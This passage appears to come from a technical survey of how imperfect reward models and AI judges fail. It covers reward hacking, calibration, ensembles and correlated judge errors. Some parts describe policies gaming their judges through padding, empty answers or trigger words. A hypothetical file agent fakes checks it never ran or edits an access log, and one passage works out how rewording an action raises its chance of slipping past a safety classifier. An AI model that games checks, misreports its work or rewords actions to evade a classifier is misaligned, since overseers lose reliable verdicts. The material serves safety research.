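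The model wasn't rewarded for answering. A bare "Answer: Yes" scored about −1.1, while responses in the second half of training averaged about 1.0. Sahoo and Shenk prove that a policy that never commits to an answer is optimal under a score like this, if leaving the answer out isn't penalized. But the missing answers in their experiment may have a simpler explanation. Responses were limited to 256 tokens (words or parts of words), and by the end of training most reached that limit, so many may have been cut off before the answer on the last line. Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge that they can't yet tell whether the model learned to avoid answering or padding left no room for the answer, but in either case padding scored higher than answering.

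A second score, meant to detect this kind of theatre, rose from 0.84 to 0.98 out of 1 and stopped distinguishing good responses from bad ones. It failed because, like the oracle, it depended mostly on length.

This score was a hand-written formula with an obvious flaw, but learned oracles have stranger ones. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of errors in the automatic checks used to train language models. In one, by Zhao and colleagues, the judge was a language model that tended to approve responses that opened as if reasoning would follow. After training, 94% of the policy's outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:". In another, by Li and colleagues, five of ten training runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly into empty responses that the judge accepted.

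Wang and colleagues sort exploits by what the policy takes advantage of. The policy can exaggerate superficial features such as length or politeness, fake the reasoning behind a result, exploit the judge's biases, or tamper with the tests and records the judgement depends on. The file agent could pad its plans with reassurance, report a check for recent use that it never ran, word its requests to suit the judge, or edit the access log that shows when somebody last opened a folder. A more accurate oracle would help with the first three, but preventing the last requires making sure the agent can't edit the log.

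### Wrong approvals and wrong rejections

An oracle can approve a bad behaviour or reject a good one. Wrong approvals do more harm when the agent has other good options, because it can switch to one of those after a wrong rejection, whereas a wrong approval gives it a reason to keep doing something bad.

Random errors of either kind do little damage to training. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained a model with 8 billion parameters to write short Python programs, using unit tests as the reference oracle. For a random share of prompts, they inverted the test results of every program the model had written. With 20% of prompts inverted, the model's average score late in training stayed within one percentage point of training without errors, and with 30% it fell by about two, although the uncertainty allows for larger losses. With 50% inverted,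 the model's best score fell by 30 points. Their method compares programs written for the same prompt, so inverting the results trains the model toward the worse programs. While fewer than half of the prompts are inverted, training still favors the better programs on average.

A learned judge did more harm. When a 4-billion-parameter model predicted the test results, the policy's true reward peaked early at 0.704 and then declined while the judge's score rose. True reward reached 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.900 with the real tests. Both judges recognised more than 90% of the correct results, but a larger share of the small judge's approvals were wrong. This fits the view that wrong approvals do more damage than wrong rejections, but Plesner and colleagues caution against that conclusion because they ran each judge only once and the judges differed in other ways.

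They also varied the rates of the two errors separately, but that experiment cannot settle the matter. If either error is applied to every program for a prompt, all the programs get the same result and there is nothing to learn from. Swapping the two rates therefore barely changes the training signal.

More direct evidence comes from an experiment by Rad and colleagues, also on writing code, which Gupta and Joshi report. It held constant the quantity

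J = 1 − (rate of wrong approvals) − (rate of wrong rejections)

which measures how much information an oracle with random errors provides. At J = 0.3, the trained model scored 16.0 when most errors were wrong rejections and 14.6 when most were wrong approvals, compared with 20.8 without errors. Wrong approvals cost more, but the difference of 1.4 is small next to the loss that both kinds caused.

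The difference becomes much larger when the policy can trigger the wrong approvals at will. Gupta and Joshi describe arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues where the checker approved any answer that contained a particular word. When the word was "python", the share of correct answers fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under an accurate checker. When the checker instead approved answers that opened with "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. The policy did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. The damage depended on how often the policy produced the trigger before training and how much it gained by doing so.

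A checker's average error rate can therefore be a poor guide to how well training will go. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) compares a checker that accepted numbers slightly above or below the right answer with one that accepted wrong numbers on only one side of it. The one-sided checker made fewer mistakes to begin with but led to worse results, probably because it pushed the model steadily in one direction.

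Policies can also adapt to wrong rejections. One model learned to answer in Chinese because the checker rejected English, which didn't hurt correctness. But if an oracle rejects everything in some area, the policy can't learn anything there, and Gupta and Joshi report that progress stalls. An oracle used for prohibitions could likewise make an agent useless without making it dangerous.

Language models acting as judges lean towards approval. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that a model checking its own answers to olympiad problems flagged only 9% to 13% of the wrong ones, although its rejections were nearly always right. Suppose 60% of an agent's answers are wrong, and its judge catches a tenth of those and approves every right one. Then 57% of the approved answers are wrong, and letting the agent retry until the judge approves doesn't lower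 that share. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) cites earlier work concluding that wrong approvals limit what retrying can achieve, however much computing is used.

An approval from such a judge is poor grounds for permitting an action, though a rejection is good grounds for prohibiting one. Approvals become even less reliable when an agent that wants something the rules forbid can try repeatedly. Claude Code's classifier missed 17% of overstepping actions. If each rewording of such an action had an independent 17% chance of passing, at least one of four attempts would pass 53% of the time. Verdicts on rewordings of the same action are not independent, so the figure could well be lower, but it could also be higher for an agent that has learned which wordings pass.

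### When the result could be catastrophic

Most of these failures wasted a training run. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), study when the same process leads to disaster. In their model, an agent chooses among a very large number of outcomes using an objective that only partly reflects the true reward. Aouad and colleagues, who use a similar model, summarise the result as catastrophic performance with high probability.

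The proof treats the true rewards of different outcomes as independent. It shows that for the agent to choose well more often than chance, the objective must contain a minimum amount of information, measured in nats, about the true reward. If only one outcome in a million is acceptable, the agent needs an objective with at least 6.2 nats of information about that choice to pick an acceptable outcome half the time. Because the outcomes are independent, information about one choice doesn't help with the next.

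How worrying this is depends on what fraction of the agent's options are disastrous. If nine outcomes in ten are acceptable, even a worthless objective leads to an acceptable one 90% of the time. Most of the file agent's options are acceptable. An agent that could rearrange an economy might have many more ways to ruin it than to improve it. Independence is also a strong assumption, since an agent that has learned not to delete one family's photographs can usually generalize that rule to another family's.

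An agent that stays close to a safe base policy has some protection, but how much depends on how it searches. Suppose the base policy does something catastrophic once in a million times. Best-of-100 can raise that chance to at most 100 in a million, even if the oracle gives the catastrophe its highest score, because the catastrophe has to appear among the 100 draws. The KL divergence of best-of-100 from the base policy is 3.6 nats. Another policy with the same divergence could choose the catastrophe 31% of the time, because KL divergence is an average and can stay this low even when one rare behaviour becomes far more likely. Quantilisers, which choose at random from the better-scoring behaviours instead of taking the best, limit how much more likely any single behaviour can become.

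## What the oracle's confidence is worth

Many learned oracles attach a probability to each answer. An agent relies on that probability when it applies a threshold rule, subtracts a penalty for likely wrongdoing or works out whether a question is worth asking. All three go wrong if actions rated 90% likely to be acceptable are acceptable only 60% of the time. Even a correct figure of 90% can be less informative than it seems about the particular action an agent is about to take.

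### Calibration and how to measure it

A preference oracle is calibrated if its probabilities match frequencies. For example, among the pairs where it gives the first option a 70% chance of being preferred, the reference oracle should prefer that option 70% of the time.

The usual measure is expected calibration error. The tester sorts the predictions into bins of similar probability, finds the gap in each bin between the average stated probability and the actual frequency, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of cases:

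ECE = Σ (nₘ/n) · |frequencyₘ − stated probabilityₘ|

Here is the calculation for 100 comparisons, using the probability that the oracle gave to its own choice.

| Stated probability | Comparisons | Oracle right | Frequency | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 10 | 3 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| 0.7 | 30 | 21 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 60 | 51 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

The expected calibration error is 0.06. A plain average of the three gaps would be 0.12, because it counts the 10 comparisons in the top row as heavily as the 60 in the bottom row. Small bins are also noisy. An oracle that is right 60% of the time will get three or fewer out of 10 right about 5% of the time.

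Calibration differs from accuracy, which is how often the oracle picks the option that the reference oracle prefers. An oracle that answers 50% to every comparison, with the options in random order, is perfectly calibrated but no more accurate than chance. If an oracle is right 80% of the time but always reports 99% confidence, it is accurate but badly calibrated. Shrinking all its score differences fixes this by lowering its confidence without changing which options it picks.

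Calibration also doesn't show whether an oracle can detect unfamiliar cases. Suppose 1% of cases are of a kind absent from the oracle's training data, and it gives 90% confidence to its answers on them when only half are right. This adds at most 0.004 to its expected calibration error, too little to notice, but an agent that often encounters such cases would be badly misled. An agent that draws several candidates for one request also needs an oracle that can rank them, which good calibration across many different requests doesn't guarantee.

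### Stated probabilities and token probabilities

A developer can ask a language model for the probability that answer A is better than answer B, or ask only for a verdict and read off the probability the model assigned to the letter "A" (the token probability). *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) compared the two methods on 490 pairs of answers, sorting each method's probabilities into five bins. The average gap between the probability and how often A won was 12 percentage points for stated probabilities and 27 for token probabilities. In the top bin, token probabilities averaged 98%, but A won only 61% of the time. For stated probabilities, the top bin averaged 88%, and A won 76% of the time.

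These are plain averages of the five gaps, not expected calibration errors. Most of the token probabilities fell in the two outermost bins, where the gaps were 0.29 and 0.37, so weighting the bins by size would probably make the token probabilities look slightly worse. The stated probabilities were not very informative in the middle of the range either, where A won 53% of the pairs in a bin that averaged 43% and 46% of those in a bin that averaged 69%. In a separate test, Landesberg asked a judge for 95% confidence intervals around its scores, and the intervals contained the reference score 74% of the time.

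Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, measured expected calibration error for two small language models on 1,000 comparisons.

| Source of the probability | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Stated directly | 0.118 | 0.185 |
| Stated after written reasoning | 0.087 | 0.169 |
| Share of 30 sampled verdicts | 0.137 | 0.208 |
| Token probability | 0.129 | 0.210 |
| Token probability, rescaled | 0.083 | 0.153 |
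| Stated, after training | 0.088 | 0.102 |

Here too, stated probabilities were slightly better than raw token probabilities. But rescaling the token probabilities with a single number, chosen on separate labelled data, made them better than the stated ones. Much of the error in token probabilities is therefore due to their scale, which a developer with some labelled data can correct.

The training in the last row rewarded the model with 1 − (p − y)², where p is its stated probability and y is 1 if the label favoured that answer and 0 otherwise. Under this reward, the model earns the most on average by reporting the true probability. If 70% of labels favour an answer, reporting 70% earns 0.79 on average, while reporting 100% earns 0.70. Training also made the judges more accurate. Gemma agreed with the majority 78% of the time before training and 87% after. However, the labels came from another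 language model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, playing randomly chosen characters. The experiment therefore shows that a judge can learn to predict the opinions of a simulated panel, which may differ from those of people.

Kargi and Salinas (2026), in *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings*, compared language models' marks with human votes between chatbot answers. Eight models each marked the answers in about 25,000 pairs on six criteria, from 1 to 10. For each judge, the researchers multiplied the difference between the two answers' average marks by a factor β, used the result as the score difference in the Bradley–Terry formula, and chose the β that best explained the votes. For the best-calibrated judge, Qwen3-32B, the expected calibration error was 0.14 with β at 1 and 0.03 after fitting. Setting β to 1 assumes that one mark equals one unit of log-odds, which nothing guarantees, so the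 error of 0.14 isn't really a fault in the judge. The fitted values ranged from 0.36 to 0.60, so a lead of two marks means a 67% chance of winning with one judge and 77% with another.

The fit excluded tied votes, which were about 40% of the total. The oracle's probabilities therefore apply only when a person would pick a side, and the agent doesn't know in advance whether they would.

A good fit on one dataset may also fail to carry over to another. The votes came mostly from English conversations. On a set of French conversations, β for the judge Qwen3.5-27B fell from 0.60 to 0.14, so a two-mark lead corresponded to a probability of only 57%, compared with 77% under the old conversion. Qwen3-32B did no better in French and changed its preferred answer in 46.8% of comparisons when the two answers swapped places. For the other five judges tested, the old β worked almost as well as a new one.

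Kargi and Salinas also calculated an interval for each chatbot's overall rating that should, 90% of the time, contain the rating human votes would give it. With the five reliable judges, intervals calibrated on the original data covered 82.4% of ratings on the French data and 71.2% on a newer collection. Recalibrating with human votes from the new data raised both figures to about 94%. A developer therefore needs new human judgements to check whether the oracle's earlier confidence levels are still accurate.

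### Probabilities when people disagree

When people disagree about a case, Li and colleagues take the correct probability to be the share of the population that prefers each answer. This is a stricter standard than calibration. Suppose everyone prefers archiving the photographs to deleting them, but only 40% prefer emailing the owner to telephoning her. An oracle that gives 70% to both archiving and emailing is calibrated over these two cases, because 70% is the average of 100% and 40%, but wrong about each.

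*Evaluating Human-LLM Alignment on Visualization Preference* (Bakshi, Wang and Shahid, 2026) tested whether judges reflect such disagreement. A panel of ten people saw 24 pairs of charts, each pair showing the same data in two reasonable ways, and could choose either chart or neither. Five language models judged each pair repeatedly, with randomness in their answers, which gave each model a spread of verdicts to compare with the panel's.

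Four of the models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, were more certain than the panel on 21 to 24 of the 24 pairs. A simulated judge that matched the panel's split, as closely as it can be estimated from ten votes, was more certain than the panel on only 11 pairs on average. The typical model's verdicts had about 0.9 bits less entropy than the panel's, roughly the difference between a unanimous vote and a seven-to-three split. For example, the panel voted nine to one against a scatter plot of stock prices, while all four models chose the other chart every time.

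The fifth model, Phi-4, came close to the right amount of disagreement, but in 57% of its responses it misidentified the type of chart or didn't name one. Its verdicts seem to have varied because it misinterpreted the charts, so a realistic spread of verdicts isn't enough to show that a model captures how people differ. The panel was small and made up of people used to reading charts, so we can't tell from this study how widely the effect holds. The study also measured only how the verdicts varied, and the same models might have expressed more uncertainty if asked for a probability.

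For an agent, this false certainty matters most near a threshold. If three people in ten think an action is wrong and the oracle approves it on every run, the agent has no sign that people disagree about it.

### Recognising unfamiliar cases

An oracle's probability of 50% can mean that people are evenly divided or that the oracle has too little data to predict what they prefer. Collecting more comparisons would help only in the second case. To tell the two apart, developers estimate how far off the oracle's scores might be.

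One method is to measure how much several oracles disagree, as Christiano's team did to choose its questions. The oracles can be separate models or small scoring layers on top of one language model. If five oracles all give 50%, the case is probably close. If their answers range from 5% to 95%, the average may still be 50%, but the training data don't determine the answer. Another method is to train a single scoring layer and calculate which other settings of that layer would fit the data nearly as well.

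*RewardUQ* (2026) treats all these methods as giving each answer a score and a margin of error. Suppose archiving the photographs scores 2 with a margin of 0.5, and deleting them scores 1 with a margin of 0.6. The 1-point difference gives a 73% chance that people prefer archiving. With the margins included, the difference could be anywhere from −0.1 to 2.1, so the chance ranges from 48% to 89%. The oracle counts as confident only when the two scores' intervals don't overlap, and these overlap between 1.5 and 1.6.

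*RewardUQ* compares four such methods, including two kinds of ensemble, on a standard benchmark of preferences. Its main score rewards confident right answers and penalises confident wrong ones. Fitting a single layer did best in most settings, but did worse than an ensemble of scoring layers after training on one of the three datasets. The choice of starting model mattered more than the method. Models already trained to predict preferences on about 26 million comparisons gave better results than general ones, especially when the rest of the network stayed fixed.

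Expected calibration error was typically below 0.10 for all four methods. Larger models tended to be more overconfident, so their greater accuracy improved the main score by smaller and smaller amounts. The error measure for the ranges counts only frequencies that fall outside them, so an oracle that gave a range from 0% to 100% for every comparison would score perfectly.

The experiments tested the models on data that differed from their training data but still consisted of ordinary comparisons between chatbot answers. They didn't test how the ranges behave when an agent searches for high scores, which makes unfamiliar cases common. Scoring layers that share one network could also fail together. If the network's output doesn't reflect that a folder belongs to someone on leave, none of the 20 layers on top of it can take that into account, and they may all produce nearly the same wrong score.

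### Choosing among answers to one request

Landesberg's main experiment is about choosing one of four answers to a prompt. It used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, and the four answers to each prompt were of similar quality. GPT-5 scored every answer separately from 0 to 100, and the dataset supplied a reference score for each.

Across all 20,000 answers, the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.47, which many developers would accept. To see what this was worth for best-of-4, Landesberg measured recovery, the share of the possible improvement over a random choice that the judge achieves:

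recovery = (judge's choice − random choice) / (best choice − random choice)

where each term is an average reference score. For example, if a random answer is worth 6 on average and the best one 8, a judge whose choices average 6.42 has a recovery of 21%. GPT-5's recovery was 21.0%. It picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, while a random choice among four would be right about 25% of the time.

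The overall correlation was misleading because most of the variation was between prompts. Suppose the file agent's plans for clearing a temporary folder are all good, and its plans for merging two databases are all poor. If an oracle gives every clearing plan about 90 and every merging plan about 40, its scores will correlate strongly with true quality, but they won't help the agent choose between merging plans. In the experiment, differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. After subtracting each prompt's average, the correlation was only 0.27.

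A simple model shows why this second figure is the one that matters. If true values and scores are normally distributed and have a correlation of ρ across candidates for the same prompt, the winner's expected true value is ρ times that of the best candidate, so recovery equals ρ. In the earlier best-of-100 example, value and error had the same spread, which gives a correlation of 0.71, and the winner's true value of 1.77 was 71% of the possible 2.51. With ρ at 0.27, the model predicts a recovery of 27%, somewhat above the actual 21%.

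Landesberg attributes part of the shortfall to ties. The judge used only about 20 different scores and gave both answers the same score in 67% of pairs. When GPT-5 compared two answers directly, it tied on 3.9% of pairs, and recovery in choices between two answers rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. Among pairs where the separate scores had tied but the reference rated one answer higher, direct comparison was right 78.5% of the time. The judge could therefore detect differences that its scores didn't show. Some of the 7,000 pairs included a deliberately bad answer, which makes both recovery figures higher than they would be on similar answers alone.

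Direct comparison didn't always help. In a trial where judges compared every pair among four answers, GPT-4.1-mini's recovery was 12.3%, against 26.2% with separate scores, and GPT-5's was 68.6%, against 79.8%. The GPT-5 trial had only 40 prompts. With separate scores, GPT-5 had reached only 21.0% in the main experiment, so recovery evidently depends a great deal on the test set.

The gap between the two correlations is more consistent. Landesberg tested five other judges on 500 of the prompts, and each had a lower correlation within prompts than overall.

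| Judge | Overall correlation | Correlation within prompts | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70b | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

Easy cases can hide an oracle's difficulty in telling similar answers apart. Adding a deliberately bad answer for each prompt raised GPT-5's overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82, but GPT-5 was no better at distinguishing the four similar answers. In a pilot where one model wrote all four answers, as an agent drawing from its own policy would, the overall correlation was 0.70 but recovery was only 2.2%. The pilot covered just 24 prompts, so the recovery figure is very uncertain.

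Recalibrating the scores can't help with this choice, because any correction that always maps a higher score to a higher probability leaves the same answer on top. When Landesberg applied one to the five judges, the overall correlation rose by about 23% on average, but recovery fell by 0.3 percentage points. Letting the correction also depend on the answer's length raised recovery by 2.6 points, apparently by breaking ties, but the judges then ordered pairs correctly less often. Calibration is still useful for deciding whether the top answer is good enough to act on.

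### Whether a calibrated oracle is safe to follow

The case for following a calibrated oracle might run like this:

1. Of the actions that the oracle gives a 90% chance of being acceptable, 90% are acceptable.
2. The agent takes only actions with that rating.
3. So each action it takes has a 90% chance of being acceptable.
4. A 10% risk of doing wrong is low enough.

Suppose the oracle gives 1,000 actions a 90% chance of being acceptable, and 900 of them are. If the agent's task rewards only the other 100, the agent will take only those. Every action it takes will then be unacceptable, even though the oracle is perfectly calibrated.

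For instance, the file agent might find 1,000 folders that nobody has opened for a year. Nobody needs 900 of them, but the other 100 hold video from unfinished projects. The oracle's only input is when someone last opened each folder, so it rates them all the same. The agent's task is to free up space, so it deletes those 100 folders first because video takes up the most space.

The argument fails at its third step. Calibration describes all the actions with a given rating, including those the agent passes over. It carries over to the agent's choices only if, among actions with the same rating, whether the agent picks an action is unrelated to whether that action is acceptable. Otherwise the worst case depends on how selective the agent is. If the agent takes a share q of the actions rated at 90%, up to 10% divided by q of those it takes can be wrong. An agent that takes all of them is wrong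 10% of the time, one that takes half is wrong at most 20% of the time, and one that takes a tenth or fewer could be wrong every time.

This differs from the selection effect described earlier because all the scores here are equal and the selection comes from the task. The two can occur together.

The example is extreme, but tasks often reward what the rules forbid. The agent that Mujtaba and colleagues trained only to score points in text games committed 62% more violations than one that acted at random. The opposite can also happen. If the folders still in use were the smallest, the file agent would do better than the oracle's 90%.

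The other steps are also uncertain. The French data show that a rating calibrated on one set of cases can be far off on another. Whether a 10% risk is acceptable depends on how often the agent acts and how bad a wrong action is. If the agent takes 20 independent actions, each with a 90% chance of being acceptable, the chance that all of them are acceptable is about 12%.

### The Bayesian reply

Smith and Winkler (2006) gave the name "optimizer's curse" to the tendency of the option with the highest estimate to disappoint. The usual reply, which goes back to their work, is that selection causes no disappointment on average if each score is the expected value of the action given everything the agent selects on.

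The proof is short. Let I be all the information that affects the choice, V(a) the true value of action a, and s(a) = E[V(a) | I] its score. Once I is known, the chosen action a* is fixed, so

E[V(a*) | I] = s(a*)

Averaged over all possible I, the difference between the winner's true value and its score is zero, however many candidates the agent considers.

In the example with 1,000 actions, the oracle's score left out the task's reward, which affected the choice. If the oracle takes the size of each folder into account, it can give the 100 video folders a probability near zero and the other 900 a probability near one. The average probability is still 90%, but the agent no longer deletes the wrong folders. Halving the scores in the best-of-100 example is the same kind of fix, and the proof by Aouad and colleagues that true reward levels off uses the same reasoning.

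*Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, an essay on how measures tend to fail once someone optimises for them, argues that no real system can meet the condition. The expected value in the proof must come from the probabilities that actually govern the cases. A real oracle works from a prior, which is a set of hypotheses and the weight each has before any evidence. If none of the hypotheses is true, more data need not make the oracle calibrated, and its scores can stay too high however often the outcomes fall short of them.

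The essay accepts that a learner can correct errors it has seen many times. Extreme cases are harder because it has seen few of them. For example, an oracle might halve its scores because it assumes that errors are normally distributed. If the errors were heavy-tailed, it would still greatly overrate the highest-scoring actions, and a test on ordinary candidates would contain too few of those actions to expose the mistake.

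Making the oracle less certain doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Suppose it gives 40% weight to the true objective and 60% to a false one. One action scores 0 on the true objective and 1 on the false one, for an average of 0.6. Another scores 1 and 0.3, for an average of 0.58. The agent takes the first action, which is worthless. This is a reasonable gamble if the weights are right, but according to the essay, nobody has grounds to trust them that precisely.

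Stuart Armstrong, whose claims about uncertainty the essay criticises, replied in its comments. He agreed that the true objective must be among the hypotheses, and proposed ensuring this by defining the objective through the procedure that constructs it and using a very large set of candidates. He also argued that the agent is less likely to sacrifice the true objective if that objective falls steeply when something important is lost. In the example, if the first action scored −10 on the true objective instead of 0, its average score would be −3.4 and the agent would take the other action. He thought that knowing about such steep losses would lessen the problem, but left open whether it could remove it.

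Nobody in this exchange disputes the Bayesian side's theorem. The essay proves no comparable result, and it doesn't show how large the errors of a reasonable prior would be. But it does show that the theorem alone doesn't justify trusting a trained oracle, and the measurements above support this. Even on ordinary comparisons, oracles' reported probabilities are often wrong by several percentage points or more, and they rarely reflect what the agent is trying to achieve. The theorem is more useful as a guide to what information to give the oracle. If the agent chooses partly by how much space an action frees, the oracle's input should include that figure too.

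### Calibration for groups and decisions

A partial fix is to require calibration within groups of cases as well as overall, which researchers call multicalibration. If the developer of the file agent had checked large and small folders separately, the 90% rating would have failed for the large ones. Calibration over a whole population doesn't guarantee calibration within each group. Kargi and Salinas make the same point about their intervals, which can have the right coverage on average but not in every subgroup.

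The developer has to think of the groups first, and each group needs its own labelled cases. Measuring a rate near 90% to within five percentage points takes about 140 cases. Twenty yes-or-no features can be combined in more than a million ways, so nobody can check every combination.

Decision calibration is a weaker condition, which requires only that the oracle's probabilities correctly predict how much harm a given way of choosing actions will do. If an agent takes the most rewarding actions among those the oracle rates 90% likely to be right, the oracle predicts that one in ten will be wrong. The developer can test this prediction by letting the agent choose actions without carrying them out and having people judge a sample. In the example with 1,000 actions, judging even ten of the agent's choices would reveal the problem, because all ten actions would be wrong.

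A correction based on such a test changes what the agent chooses next, so the developer has to repeat the test. The result also applies only to the ways of choosing actions that the developer tested. An agent that searches more candidates or has a different task selects different actions, and the same probabilities may be wrong for them.

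## Acting on an oracle known to be imperfect

A developer who knows that an oracle makes mistakes, but not which ones, can still change how an agent uses it. The agent can lower the scores that look uncertain, search less hard for high-scoring actions, or ask a person before it acts. The developer can also update the oracle as the agent's behaviour changes. Each remedy assumes something about the errors and fails if that assumption is wrong.

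### Lowering uncertain scores

A pessimistic agent ranks its options by the oracle's score minus a multiple of the uncertainty in that score, which is usually measured by the disagreement within an ensemble of oracles. Suppose five oracles score deleting the photographs at 5, 4, 5, 4 and −3, and archiving them at 2, 2, 3, 2 and 1. Deleting has the higher average, 3 against 2, but the oracles disagree much more about it, so the agent archives the photographs if the multiple is large enough. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways of combining the scores from such an ensemble.

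| Way of combining the scores | Deleting | Archiving | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 3 | 2 | Delete |
| Lowest score | −3 | 1 | Archive |
| Average minus half the variance | −1.6 | 1.8 | Archive |

The four high scores for deleting outweigh the low one when the scores are averaged, but the low score alone is enough to stop the agent under either of the other rules.

An agent that judges an action by the lowest score any oracle gives it won't overrate the action as long as at least one oracle doesn't. In that case, an action whose lowest score is 1 is worth at least 1. But a single oracle that underrates a good action can rule it out. Subtracting a multiple of the variance among the scores is less strict, though someone has to choose the multiple, and the right choice depends on the scale of the scores, since doubling every score quadruples the variance.

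Both cautious rules need oracles whose scores share a common zero, which training on comparisons doesn't provide. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out that the lowest score is meaningless without one. If one oracle's scores all happened to be 10 points below the others', its score would always be the lowest and the other oracles would have no effect. To deal with this, they added a small penalty during training that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

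Coste and colleagues used Gao and colleagues' set-up with ensembles of five small reward models. In one version they reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement between people. With these labels and best-of-n of up to 12,500 draws, averaging the models' scores led to over-optimisation but the two cautious rules did not, and ensembles raised the final true reward by up to about 75% over a single oracle. Under reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced over-optimisation but stopped it only when combined with a small KL penalty, weighted at 0.01. A single oracle needed a weight of 0.2 to stop it, which lowered the true reward considerably.

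Eisenstein and colleagues trained reward models on human judgements and were less optimistic. At each of three sizes, they trained five language models from scratch that differed only in random seed, and made five reward models from each. For a given task and size, all 25 reward models had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary comparisons. Yet two reward models built on different language models disagreed about which of 16 answers was best more than half the time.

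An ensemble of reward models is useful only if its members differ. In a test on summarizing Reddit posts, a larger reward model rated the summaries chosen by a single reward model above the base policy's summaries 85.3% of the time. This rose to 87.3% for an ensemble built on one language model and 90% for an ensemble built on five.

The policy still exploited errors that all the ensemble members shared. About 8% of both the preferred and rejected answers in the human data were lists, but after reinforcement learning against an ensemble, about half of the policy's answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length and copied more of the original text. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because making fewer claims reduces the chance of error.

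Pessimism, which lowers a score when the oracles in an ensemble disagree, can't correct errors that all the oracles share. If all five oracles in an ensemble overrate lists by 3 points, that error adds nothing to the variance of their scores, so a penalty proportional to the variance won't correct it, however large the multiplier.

Running five large models also takes a lot of compute, so later work has looked for ensembles that need less. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) replaced three reward models with one network that had three scoring layers, and reached a similar true reward. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews other ways to save compute and cites a comparison in which ensemble members with their own small sets of extra parameters were harder to exploit than members that differed only in the scoring layer. This fits the results of Eisenstein and colleagues, since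 members that share more of a network probably share more of its errors.

### What agreement between judges is worth

Developers who use language models as judges often ask several and go with the majority. If n judges make errors with an average correlation of ρ, their votes carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent votes. The denominator is the factor by which correlation inflates the variance of an average. As n grows, the result approaches 1/ρ, so at a correlation of 0.2 even a thousand judges are worth no more than five independent ones.

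Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured this correlation in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. They made ten judges from five small open-weight models, each with two prompts, and found an average correlation of 0.21 on 1,133 comparisons. The ten votes were therefore worth about 3.5 independent votes.

Stronger judges were more accurate, but their errors overlapped more. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so their three votes were worth only 1.4 independent votes. Choosing judges from different companies didn't reduce the overlap. The average correlation was 0.42 between frontier models from different companies and 0.40 between three Gemini models.

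Suppose the file agent asks two judges which of two actions is better. Each judge is wrong 8% of the time, and their errors have a correlation of 0.56. Both are then wrong in 0.08² + 0.56 × 0.08 × 0.92, or 4.8%, of cases, compared with 0.6% if their errors were independent. When one judge is wrong, the other is also wrong 60% of the time. Their agreement therefore lowers the chance of error only from 8% to about 5%, while agreement between independent judges would lower it to below 1%.

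A majority vote can even be less accurate than its average member. On a set of safety comparisons, the same three frontier judges were right 71% of the time on average, but their majority verdict was right only 68% of the time, with ties counted as errors. A mixed group of six frontier and five open-weight judges reached 71.3%. But on the general comparisons, the mixed group scored 91.5% and the three frontier judges scored 93.3%, so adding independent evidence doesn't always improve the vote.

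Hossain and colleagues also tested a score that discounts redundant agreement. It divides the number of judges in the majority by the square root of the sum of all entries in their correlation matrix. A majority of three independent judges gets 1.73 and a majority of two gets 1.41, but three judges with pairwise correlations of 0.56 get only 1.19. A developer could use the score to decide which verdicts to trust, after estimating the correlations from cases with reliable labels.

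This discount suits errors that most judges share. If a small group of judges makes errors that the others don't, the average correlation can fall even as the majority verdict becomes less reliable. Counting only the supporters outside that group then works better. The researchers therefore propose using trusted examples to choose the voting rule. On eight datasets about factual accuracy, their procedure selected a plain majority every time, so the more elaborate rules may seldom be needed.

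### Cautious sampling with one oracle

An agent with a single oracle has no disagreement to measure. But it can limit how far it follows high scores for behaviour that its base policy rarely produces, where a developer has had little chance to check the oracle. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, work out how far an agent should go. They describe the oracle by ε², its average squared error over behaviour drawn from the base policy π₀. If the agent follows another policy π, the oracle's average error on the agent's behaviour is at most

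√(C · ε²), where C = Σ π(y)²/π₀(y)

C is 1 for the base policy and grows as π concentrates on behaviour that the base policy seldom shows. The bound follows because the average error under π equals the average, under π₀, of the error times π/π₀. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most the square root of the product of the two factors' mean squares, ε² and C. With ε at 0.1, the bound on the average error is 0.2 when C is 4 and 1 when C is 100.

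Their method, inference-time pessimism, trades the score against C. It samples approximately from

π(y) = π₀(y) · max(0, (r(y) − λ)/β)

where the developer chooses β, and λ is the value that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The agent never chooses behaviour that scores below λ. Above λ, the increase in probability is proportional to the score, whereas the reweighting formula described earlier increases it exponentially.

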